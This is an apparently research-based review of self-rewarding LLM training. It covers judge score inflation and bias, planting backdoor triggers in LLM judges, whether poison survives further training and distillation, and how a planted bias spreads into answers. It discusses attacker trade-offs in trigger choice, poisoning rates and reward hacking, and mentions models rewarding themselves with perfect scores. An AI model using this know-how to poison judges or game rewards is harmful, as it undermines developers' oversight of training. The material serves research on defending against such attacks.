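Wu and colleagues recorded how the meta-judge picked its winners in the two rounds that used it. The first meta-judge was the model before any DPO training, and the second was the same model one round later.

| | First meta-judge | Second meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment with the higher score wins (%) | 63.04 | 97.68 |
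| Judgment in first position wins, equal scores (%) | 47.79 | 87.75 |
| Judgment in first position wins, different scores (%) | 41.12 | 56.18 |

The second meta-judge almost always picked the judgment with the higher score. When the scores were equal, it usually picked whichever judgment came first, so the reasoning in the judgments could not have had much influence on its choices.

Preferring the higher of two scores is reasonable when a judge marks too harshly, because the higher score will usually be more accurate. But this judge was already giving 4.1 out of 5 on average, so it is hard to believe that the higher score was more accurate 98 times in 100.

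The position bias probably did less harm than its size suggests. Each pair appears in both orders, so a meta-judge that always picks the first judgment gives each judgment one win, which wastes the comparison but favors neither. Reversing the order doesn't correct the preference for high scores, because a judgment's score is the same in either position.

Pair selection can turn a mild preference for high scores into a strong one. In an invented example, five of an answer's eleven judgments give it a 5 and six give it a 4. A judgment with a 5 beats one with a 4 in 63 per cent of comparisons, and judgments with equal scores split evenly. Over 20 comparisons each, a judgment with a 5 wins 11.6 on average and one with a 4 wins 8.7. The method keeps only the top and bottom judgments in the ranking, so the chosen one will usually contain a 5 and the rejected one a 4. DPO then makes the model more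 likely to give such an answer a 5.

Selecting the answer with the most varied scores makes this worse, because it ensures that judgments with different scores are compared whenever any answer to the prompt has them.

After two rounds, the judge's mean rating of test answers had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7. These answers all came from the original Llama model, so the rise came from a change in the judge, not better answers.

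The change in the meta-judge is harder to explain because the training data contained no comparisons of judgments. Perhaps a model that has learned to write high scores also rates judgments with high scores as more plausible. That would create a feedback loop, in which the preference for high scores leads the judge to give higher scores, which in turn strengthens the preference. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which also doesn't account for the growth in position bias, since the training pairs gave the model no order to learn from.

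### Score inflation and ranking bias

A rise in the average score does not necessarily affect the policy. If the judge adds the same amount to every answer's score, the answers keep their order, the two length-control tiers move up together, and DPO trains on the same pairs.

The same holds for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that many later systems use. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives answer $i$, with score $r_i$, the advantage

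$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Adding a constant to every score raises $\mu$ by the same constant, so the advantages don't change.

A developer who monitors only the judge's mean score may notice a less harmful bias before a more harmful one. For example, four answers might deserve 4.8, 4.5, 3.9 and 3.2 on a scale that stops at 5. If the judge adds 0.6 to each, the scores become 5.0, 5.0, 4.5 and 3.8, and the best two answers tie. If it adds 0.6 only to the second answer, because that answer contains a favoured phrase, the second answer gets 5.0 and becomes the chosen one. The mean rises by 0.475 in the first case and by 0.125 in the second, although the second does more to teach the policy a bad habit.

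*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that under GRPO, a judge that gives every answer in a group the same score adds nothing to their ranking. When the scores are nearly the same, a small bias can determine the ranking. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score 4.9 and the eighth, which has the favoured phrase, scores 5.0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would get from a two-point lead. DPO also ignores the margin when it forms a pair from the highest and lowest scores. Score inflation can therefore strengthen a ranking bias by removing the score differences that reflect real quality and would otherwise outweigh it.

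Wu and colleagues saw some of this squeezing. As scores approached the maximum, the judge became less able to tell answers apart. It also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Wu and colleagues note in the first version of their paper that these fractions preserved some of the distinctions between good answers.

An experiment with a fixed judge supports distinguishing shared scores from differences in ranking. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a preference for one animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by another copy of the model. In many of their settings, training the second copy on these scores with GRPO shifted its preferences towards that animal. In two settings, they then removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals.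 The preference no longer transferred, even though training still used the far larger part that the judges shared.

### Why agreement with GPT-4 did not collapse

The judge could still rank answers despite its inflated scores. Wu and colleagues had each version of the judge score seven answers per prompt, again from the original Llama model, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They had GPT-4 choose the better of the two, counting ties as half an agreement. The judge and GPT-4 agreed 61.66 per cent of the time before the first round and 61.57 per cent after the second, when the mean score had passed 4.7. Most of the inflation must therefore have been uniform and harmless, at least on these answers.

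The same figures weaken the case for judge training. Agreement rose above its starting point only in rounds three and four, after that training had ended. Without the meta-judge, it fell to about 55 per cent and then recovered to 64.44, nearly level with the main experiment. Judge training seems to have prevented an early dip more than it improved the judge. Agreement with human rankings showed no steady trend either, going from 63.20 per cent to 57.73, then 66.64, 63.35 and 62.96.

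### Consequences for a planted bias

The meta-judge's preference for high scores went from mild to nearly absolute, but a developer watching the win rate and the agreement with GPT-4 would have seen nothing alarming. A planted bias might also grow unnoticed. The meta-judge is a poor safeguard against poisoning too, because it shares its weights with the policy and the judge, so anything an attacker put into them affects all three roles.

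The choice of answers for judge training could even protect a planted bias. If the poisoned judge gives a 5 every time it sees the trigger, the eleven scores don't vary and the method will pick some other answer for the meta-judge to examine. If the bias were less reliable and produced a 5 in some judgments and a 3 in others, the method would be more likely to pick the answer, but a meta-judge like the second one would then prefer the 5s and reinforce the bias. A planted bias that lowered scores, for example for answers that mention a competitor's product, would tend to fade, because the meta-judge would prefer the higher scores in judgments the bias hadn't affected.

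These are inferences from the design, and the measured growth in the preference for high scores doesn't carry over directly to a trigger. Every judgment contains a score, so that preference could affect nearly every judgment pair, whereas a trigger might appear in only a few pairs or none. If scores rise generally, answers without the trigger could also get a 5, which would erase the attacker's advantage. The bias was measured only up to the second meta-judge, so it's unknown whether two further rounds without judge training reduced the preference or left it in place.

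### Later systems that train the judge

The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gains from meta-rewarding slowed in later rounds, and suggests that the model's answers had drifted too far from human-written ones. Later researchers seem to have worked more on changing the design than on repeating the bias measurements.

The commonest change is to give the judge an external anchor. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, argue that a model which learns to judge only from its own data may end up exploiting its own weaknesses. Their model scores its own answers to open-ended prompts, but it also practises ranking answers from public preference datasets. Its reward for ranking $N$ answers is Kendall's $\tau$,

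$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$ and $g_i$ is the answer's place in the known ranking, on a scale where higher is better. Each pair in the right order adds to the reward, each pair in the wrong order subtracts from it, and each tie adds nothing. Adding a point to every score therefore earns the judge nothing, and giving every answer a 5 reduces its reward to zero. Meta-rewarding had no such brake on inflation.

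Anchoring the judge with preference data made a large difference on RewardBench, a test of judging. The model averaged 84.70 per cent after training on preference data and self-scored prompts, but 62.39 per cent when reasoning problems replaced the preference data. As a defence against poisoning, the preference data has the same weaknesses as the human rankings in Yuan and colleagues' filter. It is weak against triggers that never occur in the data and against tampering with the data itself.

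*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a Meta project on models that handle images as well as text, checks the model's judgments without human labels. For open-ended tasks, the researchers insert errors into an answer, so they know the original is better, and keep only the judgments in which the model picks the original. For questions with definite answers, they rely on a majority vote among the model's own attempts, which would let through any error the model makes most of the time.

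Developers disagree about whether the judge should change during training. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that training the evaluator on the current policy's answers helped, while further training on an older policy's answers could make the evaluator worse. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on chemistry models, freezes the judge so that the policy trains toward a fixed target. Others compromise by freezing the model that assigns the scores and training the one that writes the rubrics, as in *EvoLM* (2026) and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026). In the latter, the policy and the rubric writer share weights. A bias in those weights could not alter a score directly, but it could still affect the criteria.

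In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) let one model write questions, answer them and judge the results, but rewarded the judge only for presenting its score in the right format. That reward doesn't favour generous scores or correct unfair ones. Performance improved for more than 250 steps of training, and without the judge's training, the model's score on a broad set of benchmarks was 2.63 points lower. Those benchmarks were scored against known answers, so the gain didn't come only from the model approving its own work. The experiment didn't track judging bias, which the judge could still have acquired through the weights it shares with the other roles.

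Training the judge may have side effects on the policy even when the training is anchored to verified answers. *SPARK* (2025) reuses answers checked by a rule to teach the same model to judge and to correct mistakes, and reports gains in both reasoning and judging. When Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, adapted the method to programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of training solutions that passed their tests rose from 59 to 70 per cent over six rounds. But on HumanEval, a separate set of problems, the success rate fell from 79.6 to 77.4 per cent. By the fifth round, the model had moved about 34 times as far from its reference model, in KL terms, as a model trained only on the results of running the code, despite a stronger penalty on such movement. This was a single run, and repairing faulty programs was weighted twenty times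 as heavily as judging, so the repair training may have caused most of the drift.

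## Planting a trigger in a judge, and whether later training removes it

To test poisoning directly, a researcher would plant a bias in the judge of a self-rewarding loop, run the loop for several rounds and measure the bias after each one. Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no such experiment. In the closest experiments, as in Wu and colleagues' measurement of inflation, nobody planted a bias. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, self-play made the policy's wrong answers more convincing, so that even a frozen copy of the original judge accepted more of them. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Llama and Mistral models whose own grades set their reward learned to give themselves perfect tens while ignoring the task.

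Some researchers have planted triggers in judges but did not put those judges in a training loop. Others have planted triggers in models that write answers and then trained those models further, but those models did not judge answers. Any conclusion about a self-rewarding loop therefore has to combine these two kinds of evidence.

### A trigger in a separate judge

For *BadJudge*, Tong and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on worked judgments with scores from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10 per cent of them. A second model then answered 80 prompts and put the trigger in every answer. The answers were poor, scoring about 1.7 on average from GPT-4o-mini and mostly between 1.3 and 1.8 from an unpoisoned judge, so a high score from the poisoned judge had to come from the trigger.

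The attack worked better when the attacker controlled more of the training data. The table gives the average score before and after poisoning the judge, when the trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a sentence structure.

| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Style | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (text posted on the web) | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Answers and marks (a malicious annotator) | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
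| Answers, marks and selection (tampered weights) | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

The differences come from whether anything besides the trigger could explain a high score. Someone who only posts text can't set the scores, so Tong and colleagues simulated this attacker by adding the trigger to answers that already had a 5. The quality of those answers accounted for their scores, which left little for the trigger to explain. The attacker with full control picked answers with lower scores and changed them all to 5, so only the trigger could explain the new scores.

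The result that poisoning 1 per cent of the data tripled the attacker's score also assumes full control. The main text of *BadJudge* reports a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, but a table in the appendix reports a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, somewhat more than double. In both, the judge gave the top score to at least three-quarters of the answers.

Poisoning the first self-rewarding model's 1,630 judging examples at the same 1 per cent rate would take about 16 poisoned judgments. This is only an illustration, since no one has poisoned that set. Some triggers need far fewer examples than the thousand or so that Tong and colleagues poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 of 24,500 finetuning examples, and before any later training the model complied with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. If a judge learns a trigger from about as many examples, an attacker would need to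 poison 5 or 6 per cent of the seed judgments.

An ordinary quality check might not reveal the poisoning. When the trigger was a rare word and the attacker had full control, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers was 42.5 per cent before poisoning and 45.0 per cent after. An automatic method that looks for out-of-place words did little better, flagging 94 per cent of the answers with the rare word but also 83 per cent of those without it.

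Tong and colleagues also put the trigger in other parts of the judge's input. The poisoned judge gave the top score 94 per cent of the time when the trigger was in the answer, 68 per cent when it was in the rubric and 60 per cent when it was in the question. In a self-rewarding loop, only a trigger in the answer would help the attacker much. All the answers to a prompt share the same question and rubric, so a trigger in either would raise their scores together and leave the ranking mostly unchanged, like the general score inflation in the meta-rewarding experiment.

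Pairwise judges were harder to poison. With the rare-word trigger and full control, the judge preferred the attacker's model to a rival 95 per cent of the time, up from 22.5 per cent. The style and structure triggers backfired, cutting the attacker's win rate to 10 per cent or less. The test used only 80 prompts, but the differences are large and suggest that a trigger that works on a judge that scores answers separately may fail on one that compares them.

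### Why averaging two models removes most of the effect

The most effective defence in *BadJudge* was model merging, which averages the weights of two models finetuned from the same starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_B.$$

Tong and colleagues merged their poisoned pointwise judge with a pairwise judge they had also poisoned. The share of top scores fell from 93.8 per cent to zero, and the average score from 4.90 to 1.62, close to the clean judge's 1.51. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers rose to 53.8 per cent.

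To see why this can work, split each model's weights into the shared starting point $\theta_0$, the change $c$ that taught it to judge, and the change $d$ that taught it the trigger. The merged model is then

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c_A + c_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A + d_B).$$

If the two models learned similar judging skills, $c_A$ and $c_B$ point in much the same direction and their average keeps most of the skill. If they learned the trigger through different weights, averaging halves each trigger change. A model's output isn't proportional to its weights, so half the change may be too weak to alter the score. Tong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on earlier work in which averaging diluted a trigger's effect, but they did not test it on their own judges. Halving is also not always enough to disable the trigger, since merging reduced the attack's success in pairwise judging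 only from 95.0 to 58.8 per cent.

By the same formula, merging the models from two successive rounds of a self-rewarding loop would not remove a trigger planted before the first round. Both models inherit the same trigger change $d$, so averaging them leaves $d$ unchanged. For merging to work, the second model would have to come from a separate finetuning run on a starting model that the attacker hadn't reached. If the poison is in the pretraining data, every model built on that pretraining carries it.

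Tong and colleagues also tried finetuning the poisoned judge further on clean data. The share of top scores (5) fell from 93.8 to 6.25 per cent. Answers with the trigger still averaged 2.79, compared with 1.51 from the clean judge, so the trigger still seemed to raise the score by more than a point. The extra finetuning also made the judge worse, as agreement on clean answers fell to 35 per cent.

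### Survival through clean training

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between poison that survives further training, poison that survives deliberate defences, and poison that survives a change of task. Surviving further training is the most relevant here because a self-rewarding loop keeps training the model whether or not anyone suspects poison.

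The most complete test followed a trigger from pretraining to the finished model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison that linked a trigger to a harmful computer command. They then trained the models to operate a command line, using clean data for supervised finetuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They tested two triggers, a string that can occur in ordinary requests and a rare string. The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poison text.

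| Model and stage | Ordinary trigger (%) | Rare trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, after supervised finetuning | 92.0 | 13.1 |
| 4 billion, after DPO | 91.3 | 13.8 |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 10.5 |
| 1.7 billion, after reinforcement learning | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 billion, after reinforcement learning | 13.1 | 2.1 |

In the largest model, DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed either rate. Larger models were more vulnerable, although three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are a narrow basis for predicting the behavior of much larger models. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests and never produced the command on a set of ordinary command-line requests.

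Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works is a generous criterion. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 92.7 per cent would need only about an 8 per cent chance on each attempt, and a rate of 10.5 per cent would need about 0.35 per cent. An attacker who wants a single harmful command can keep trying until one attempt works. But a judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop scores each answer three times and averages the scores, so a trigger that worked 8 per cent of the time would seldom decide a preference pair.

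The measured success rate was low right after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which it would receive requests. It rose once supervised finetuning had taught that format. A judging bias in the starting weights might similarly stay undetectable until the seed examples teach the model to judge, in which case a developer who tested only the starting model would miss it.

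These results seem to contradict those of Sanderson and colleagues, who planted a trigger during finetuning and found that clean DPO brought its success rate close to zero. The disagreement is surprising because both teams took their DPO data from the same public collection of human preferences about harmless behaviour. A likely reason is that they planted different behaviours. Sanderson and colleagues' trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, which this preference data trains a model not to do, even though the trigger phrase never appears in it. Hu and colleagues' trigger made the model produce a computer command, which has little to do with the preference data. The amount of poison may also matter, since Sanderson and colleagues poisoned at most 180 finetuning examples, while the pretraining experiment used roughly 100 million tokens of poison.

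If the difference in behaviour is the main reason, clean training weakens a trigger mostly when it includes examples of the behaviour that the trigger changes. More clean examples of judging should then weaken a judge's trigger, as Tong and colleagues found, but clean training on answers should weaken it much less. The original self-rewarding loop trains the model on worked judgments only before the first round, and every later round trains it on answers.

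A reward can also fail to penalise a planted behaviour at all. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers poisoned 5 per cent of the finetuning data for a model that carries out tasks with software tools. They then trained it for one pass over the data with GRPO, rewarding only the outcome of each task. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4 to 44.6 per cent, while the trigger worked 99.7 per cent of the time both before and after. According to the paper, the model could carry out the malicious action and still complete the task, so the action never reduced its reward.

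### Why a dormant trigger gets little correction

Let $b$ be the judge's bias, the average number of points that the favoured feature adds to an answer's score. When one training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the bias changes by approximately

$$\Delta b \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta b \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

The dot product measures how much the weights that control the bias overlap with the weights the training step changes. If no training text contains the trigger, the loss depends only on how the model handles ordinary text. Suppose a step makes the judge stricter and lowers the score of an ordinary answer by 0.2. If the same answer with the trigger also loses 0.2, the difference between the two scores hasn't changed, and $\Delta b$ is zero. The loss doesn't penalize the bias because no training example shows the trigger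 causing a mistake.

In practice the product is rarely exactly zero, because a model uses the same weights for many purposes, so training on ordinary text can make the bias drift up or down. Such drift could explain why the trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments slowly weakened under clean training. The overlap was probably much larger in Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO, since training on refusals changes many of the weights that a model also uses when a harmful request contains the trigger.

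In separate runs, Sanderson and colleagues trained the poisoned model on partly poisoned preference pairs instead of clean ones, and the trigger worked after DPO. Poison in the pairs had more effect than poison in the finetuning data. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples and 0.5 per cent of the pairs gave a success rate of 60.8 per cent, while poisoning 0.5 per cent of the examples and 1 per cent of the pairs gave a rate of nearly 100 per cent. Poisoning even 4 per cent of the examples had no effect when the pairs were clean.

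With PPO and a separate reward model, the attack failed when it poisoned the policy alone or 5 per cent of the reward model's data alone, but doing both succeeded in the larger models. Poisoning a self-rewarding model could in principle do both at once, because the same weights produce the answers and the rewards. But the trigger would have to affect the model in both roles, and training a judge to overrate a phrase doesn't necessarily make the policy write it.

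Another result suggests that clean training can do lasting damage to a trigger. Sanderson and colleagues ran finetuning, DPO and PPO in sequence on a Llama model, poisoning only the first and last stages. The poisoned reward model did not restore the trigger after the clean DPO stage. When they planted the trigger during DPO instead, it persisted into PPO.

### Triggers in distillation

Further training starts from the old model's weights, so a trigger can survive because nothing changes it. In distillation, a developer trains a separate model, the student, to imitate a teacher, so a trigger can reach the student only through the teacher's answers or probabilities. In a self-rewarding loop, a trigger can persist both ways, because each round inherits the previous model's weights and also trains on data that model produced. Distillation experiments show what can pass through the data alone.

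*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) began with six existing attacks that made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. The poisoned models, used as teachers, complied with between 10 and 93 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After distillation on a clean public dataset, the students complied with less than 6 per cent, little or no more than they did without the trigger. The trigger words were rare or absent in the dataset, so the teacher's probabilities showed almost nothing about how it would respond to them.

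Triggers made of words that were common in the data did pass to the student, with success rates of up to about 60 per cent. De Muri and colleagues then removed every training prompt that contained any of the trigger's words and gradually put them back. The more of these prompts the student saw, the more strongly it responded to the complete trigger, even though the complete trigger hardly ever occurred in the data. In some model pairs, the student also became more willing to comply without the trigger. One Qwen student complied with 63 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 45 per cent without it, so a large part of the change was a general loss of caution.

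Triggers pass from teacher to student more easily when the student writes the answers itself. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the student answers each prompt and a fixed teacher supplies probabilities for every next token. This is closer to a self-rewarding loop than ordinary distillation is, because the model learns from feedback on its own answers. When about 50 of 10,000 prompts (0.5 per cent) contained the trigger, the attack succeeded in 32 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. At 2 per cent, it succeeded in 89 per cent of cases for a pair of 3-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for three conventional kinds of distillation.

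The trigger still passed from teacher to student when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful answer before the teacher scored it, so the student did not need the teacher's approval of harmful answers it had written by chance. They then took the teacher's predictions for the same prompt with and without the trigger and replaced both with a shared average. After this change, the student behaved almost the same with the trigger as without it. The transfer also weakened when they kept the differences between the predictions but swapped their direction in half the pairs. The student therefore needed a difference in the teacher's predictions that consistently accompanied the trigger. Kim and Choi's experiment with judges that favoured one animal supported the same conclusion.

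After the student was finetuned on clean data, the attack still succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues did better by rewording each prompt during distillation and checking whether the teacher's predictions changed more than a harmless rewording should change them. If so, the student learned from the predictions for the reworded prompt. This lowered the success rate from 89 to 15 per cent. A developer could try the same check on a judge, by rewording answers and distrusting scores that change too much. The rewording would have to leave the answer's quality unchanged, and no one appears to have tried the check in a self-rewarding loop.

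### When the loop exercises the trigger

A trigger in a judge can stay dormant through a self-rewarding loop, just as it can through clean training. If the policy never writes the trigger, each round amounts to clean training, and the bias might last for many rounds without affecting any answer.

The judge's bonus for the trigger can affect training once some answers contain it. Suppose the policy already writes a favoured phrase in one answer out of a thousand. With four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, about 20 prompts will get an answer with the phrase. If the bonus is large enough, those answers become the chosen ones in their pairs, and 0.4 per cent of the pairs train the policy to use the phrase. If the policy wrote the phrase only once in a million answers, the chance of it appearing at all in that round would be about 2 per cent.

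This exposure doesn't correct the bias, because the labels come from the biased judge. Clean preference data would sometimes reject an answer containing the trigger phrase, which would counteract the bias, but the poisoned judge almost always marks such an answer as chosen. Training on these pairs therefore teaches the policy to use the phrase. The effect on the judge is unclear, because the pairs contain no judgments and the judge changes only through the weights it shares with the policy.

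*DPOison-VL* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model for text and images with DPO for up to five passes over data in which 8 per cent of the pairs were poisoned. The attack remained effective after every pass, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed high. The poisoned pairs were fixed, but a self-rewarding judge would create new ones each round. Their number would depend on how often the policy produced the trigger phrase.

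An attacker therefore faces a trade-off in choosing a trigger. A rare token is hard to find by testing, and clean training seldom corrects the judge's response to it, but a clean policy almost never writes it, so the loop has nothing to reinforce. A common phrase can enter the preference pairs in the first round, but a developer who reads the answers can see it spreading. The attacker can avoid this trade-off by supplying starting weights that already make the policy write the rare token.

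## How a planted bias passes from judgments into answers

A judge's bias towards a phrase can spread only if some of the policy's answers to a prompt contain the phrase and others don't. The bias's effect therefore depends on how often the policy already writes the phrase and how large a bonus the judge gives it.

Two experiments traced how a bias passes into a policy's answers, though neither used a self-rewarding loop. In one, the researchers added a known bonus to a judge's scores. In the other, they left the scoring unchanged and trained a policy whose better answers carried the bias.

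### Selection needs a difference between answers

Suppose each answer contains the phrase with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the policy writes four answers to each prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. All four contain the phrase with probability $p^4$ and none do with probability $(1-p)^4$. The chance that the answers differ is therefore

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

The table applies this to 3,964 prompts, the number that yielded a preference pair in the first self-judged round of that loop.

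| Share of answers with the phrase | Prompts whose four answers differ | Pairs that differ if the judge ignores the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | 8 |
| 1% | 156 | 78 |
| 10% | 1,363 | 714 |
| 50% | 3,469 | 1,982 |
| 90% | 1,363 | 714 |
| 99% | 156 | 78 |
| 99.9% | 16 | 8 |

If the judge ignores the phrase, the probability that exactly one of the two answers it picks from the four contains the phrase is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the phrase's frequency among answers. The phrase then appears in the rejected answer as often as in the chosen one, so the effects roughly cancel. If the judge gives the phrase an overwhelming bonus, it chooses an answer with the phrase and rejects one without it whenever the four answers include both kinds. At a frequency of 50 per cent, the bonus raises the number of pairs favouring the phrase from 991 to 3,469 and reduces the number against it from 991 to zero.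 At 0.1 per cent, the bonus can't affect more than about 16 pairs.

The same limit applies to correction. Once 99.9 per cent of answers contain the phrase, even a judge that now penalises the phrase will have an answer without it to choose on only about 16 prompts. Generating eight answers per prompt instead of four would help a little, raising that number to about 32.

The differences also have to occur between answers to the same prompt. A policy that always uses the phrase on half the prompts and never on the rest has an overall frequency of 50 per cent, but its answers to any one prompt don't differ in the phrase, so the judge's bias can't favour one over another. Tong and colleagues' answering model put the trigger in every answer, so it would have had the same problem in a training loop.

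Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a related result for training against a fixed reward. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the formula holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, as in the DPO loss, the best possible policy has the feature at a rate $p^*$, where

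$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers with the feature, and $m_0$ is the average over its answers without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If a bonus makes $m_1$ about 2.7 times $m_0$, a feature rate of 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, but a rate of 0.1 per cent rises only to 0.27 per cent, and a rate of 99 per cent only to 99.6 per cent.

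A much larger bonus would overcome this in theory. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a bonus of one point, a phrase that appears in 0.1 per cent of answers would, by the formula, appear in 96 per cent. But the formula describes the best policy over all possible answers, and in real training the policy learns only from the answers it writes.

The sign of $m_1 - m_0$ decides whether the feature spreads, and it can vary from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested a simpler version of this condition on questions that contained a user's mistake. They compared the rewards that public reward models gave to 64 answers agreeing with the mistake and 64 correcting it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A developer who averaged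 over all the questions could conclude that the reward model scored corrections higher and miss the questions where it didn't.

### A known bonus in a fixed judge

The most direct test of a planted judging bias comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

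$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha d.$$

One judge scores the answer against a rubric to give $J_{\text{clean}}$, which runs from 0 to 1. Another checks for the favoured feature and sets $d$ to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. An answer with the feature gets a bonus of $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. This is large enough that an answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.3 gets 0.8 in total and beats an answer that scores 0.7 without the feature.

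Both judges were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was the much smaller Qwen3-4B. GRPO updated only the policy, so the bonus stayed at 0.5 throughout. The clean judge presumably has biases of its own, but in a small check its scores differed from human marks by only 0.095 on average.

The researchers tried four biases on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. The lexical bias favoured particular words, such as "empower" in the instruction tasks and a closing "feel free" in the health ones. The tone bias favoured blessings and warm closing remarks, and the self-praise bias favoured claims that the answer was good. The format bias favoured a fixed structure, which had three parts in the instruction tasks.

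The researchers defined exploitation as starting when the policy was collecting enough of the bonus and the feature was common enough among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and recorded the starting step that the pairs gave most often. The bonus thresholds were 16 to 24 per cent of its maximum, so roughly one answer in five already had the feature by the recorded step. At that frequency, even a group of four answers would include answers both with and without the feature on 59 per cent of prompts.

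| Task and bias | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Task score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions, tone | never | – | – |
| Health, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health, lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
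| Health, format | never | – | – |

The odds ratio shows whether answers that succeeded at the task were more likely to have the feature than answers that failed during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Suppose 10 of 50 successful answers and 15 of 50 unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds are 10 to 40 and 15 to 35, so the ratio is 0.58, close to the values for self-praise in the table.

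Within each task, exploitation started earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on the clean score spreads a feature that tends to appear in good answers, so the bonus has more instances to reward. If the feature tends to appear in bad answers, the bonus has to outweigh the clean score. This fits the finding that self-praise started late, although the policy could write it on request 95 per cent of the time.

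Six runs provide little evidence for the link, and a further test makes the link look weaker. The researchers reran the instruction-format and health-lexical settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and also measured the odds ratios over the first 30 steps. Three bonus sizes and two measuring periods give six comparisons between these settings. In five of them the format bias had the higher odds ratio, yet exploitation of it always began at least 180 steps later than exploitation of the health-lexical bias. The paper reports that the link held at every bonus size, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The settings involve different tasks, so the comparison doesn't refute the link, but something else clearly affects the timing.

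Part of the difference between the two features may be that the format is harder to produce. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the lexical one every time but the format only 66 per cent of the time. The format also spread slowly once it was in use, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

For the lexical bias on health questions, a larger bonus made exploitation start earlier, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3. The size of the bonus had much less effect on how fast the feature then spread. It went from 20 to 60 per cent of answers in 29 steps with the smallest bonus and 20 steps with the largest. This is probably partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can give a small lead the same advantage as a large one.

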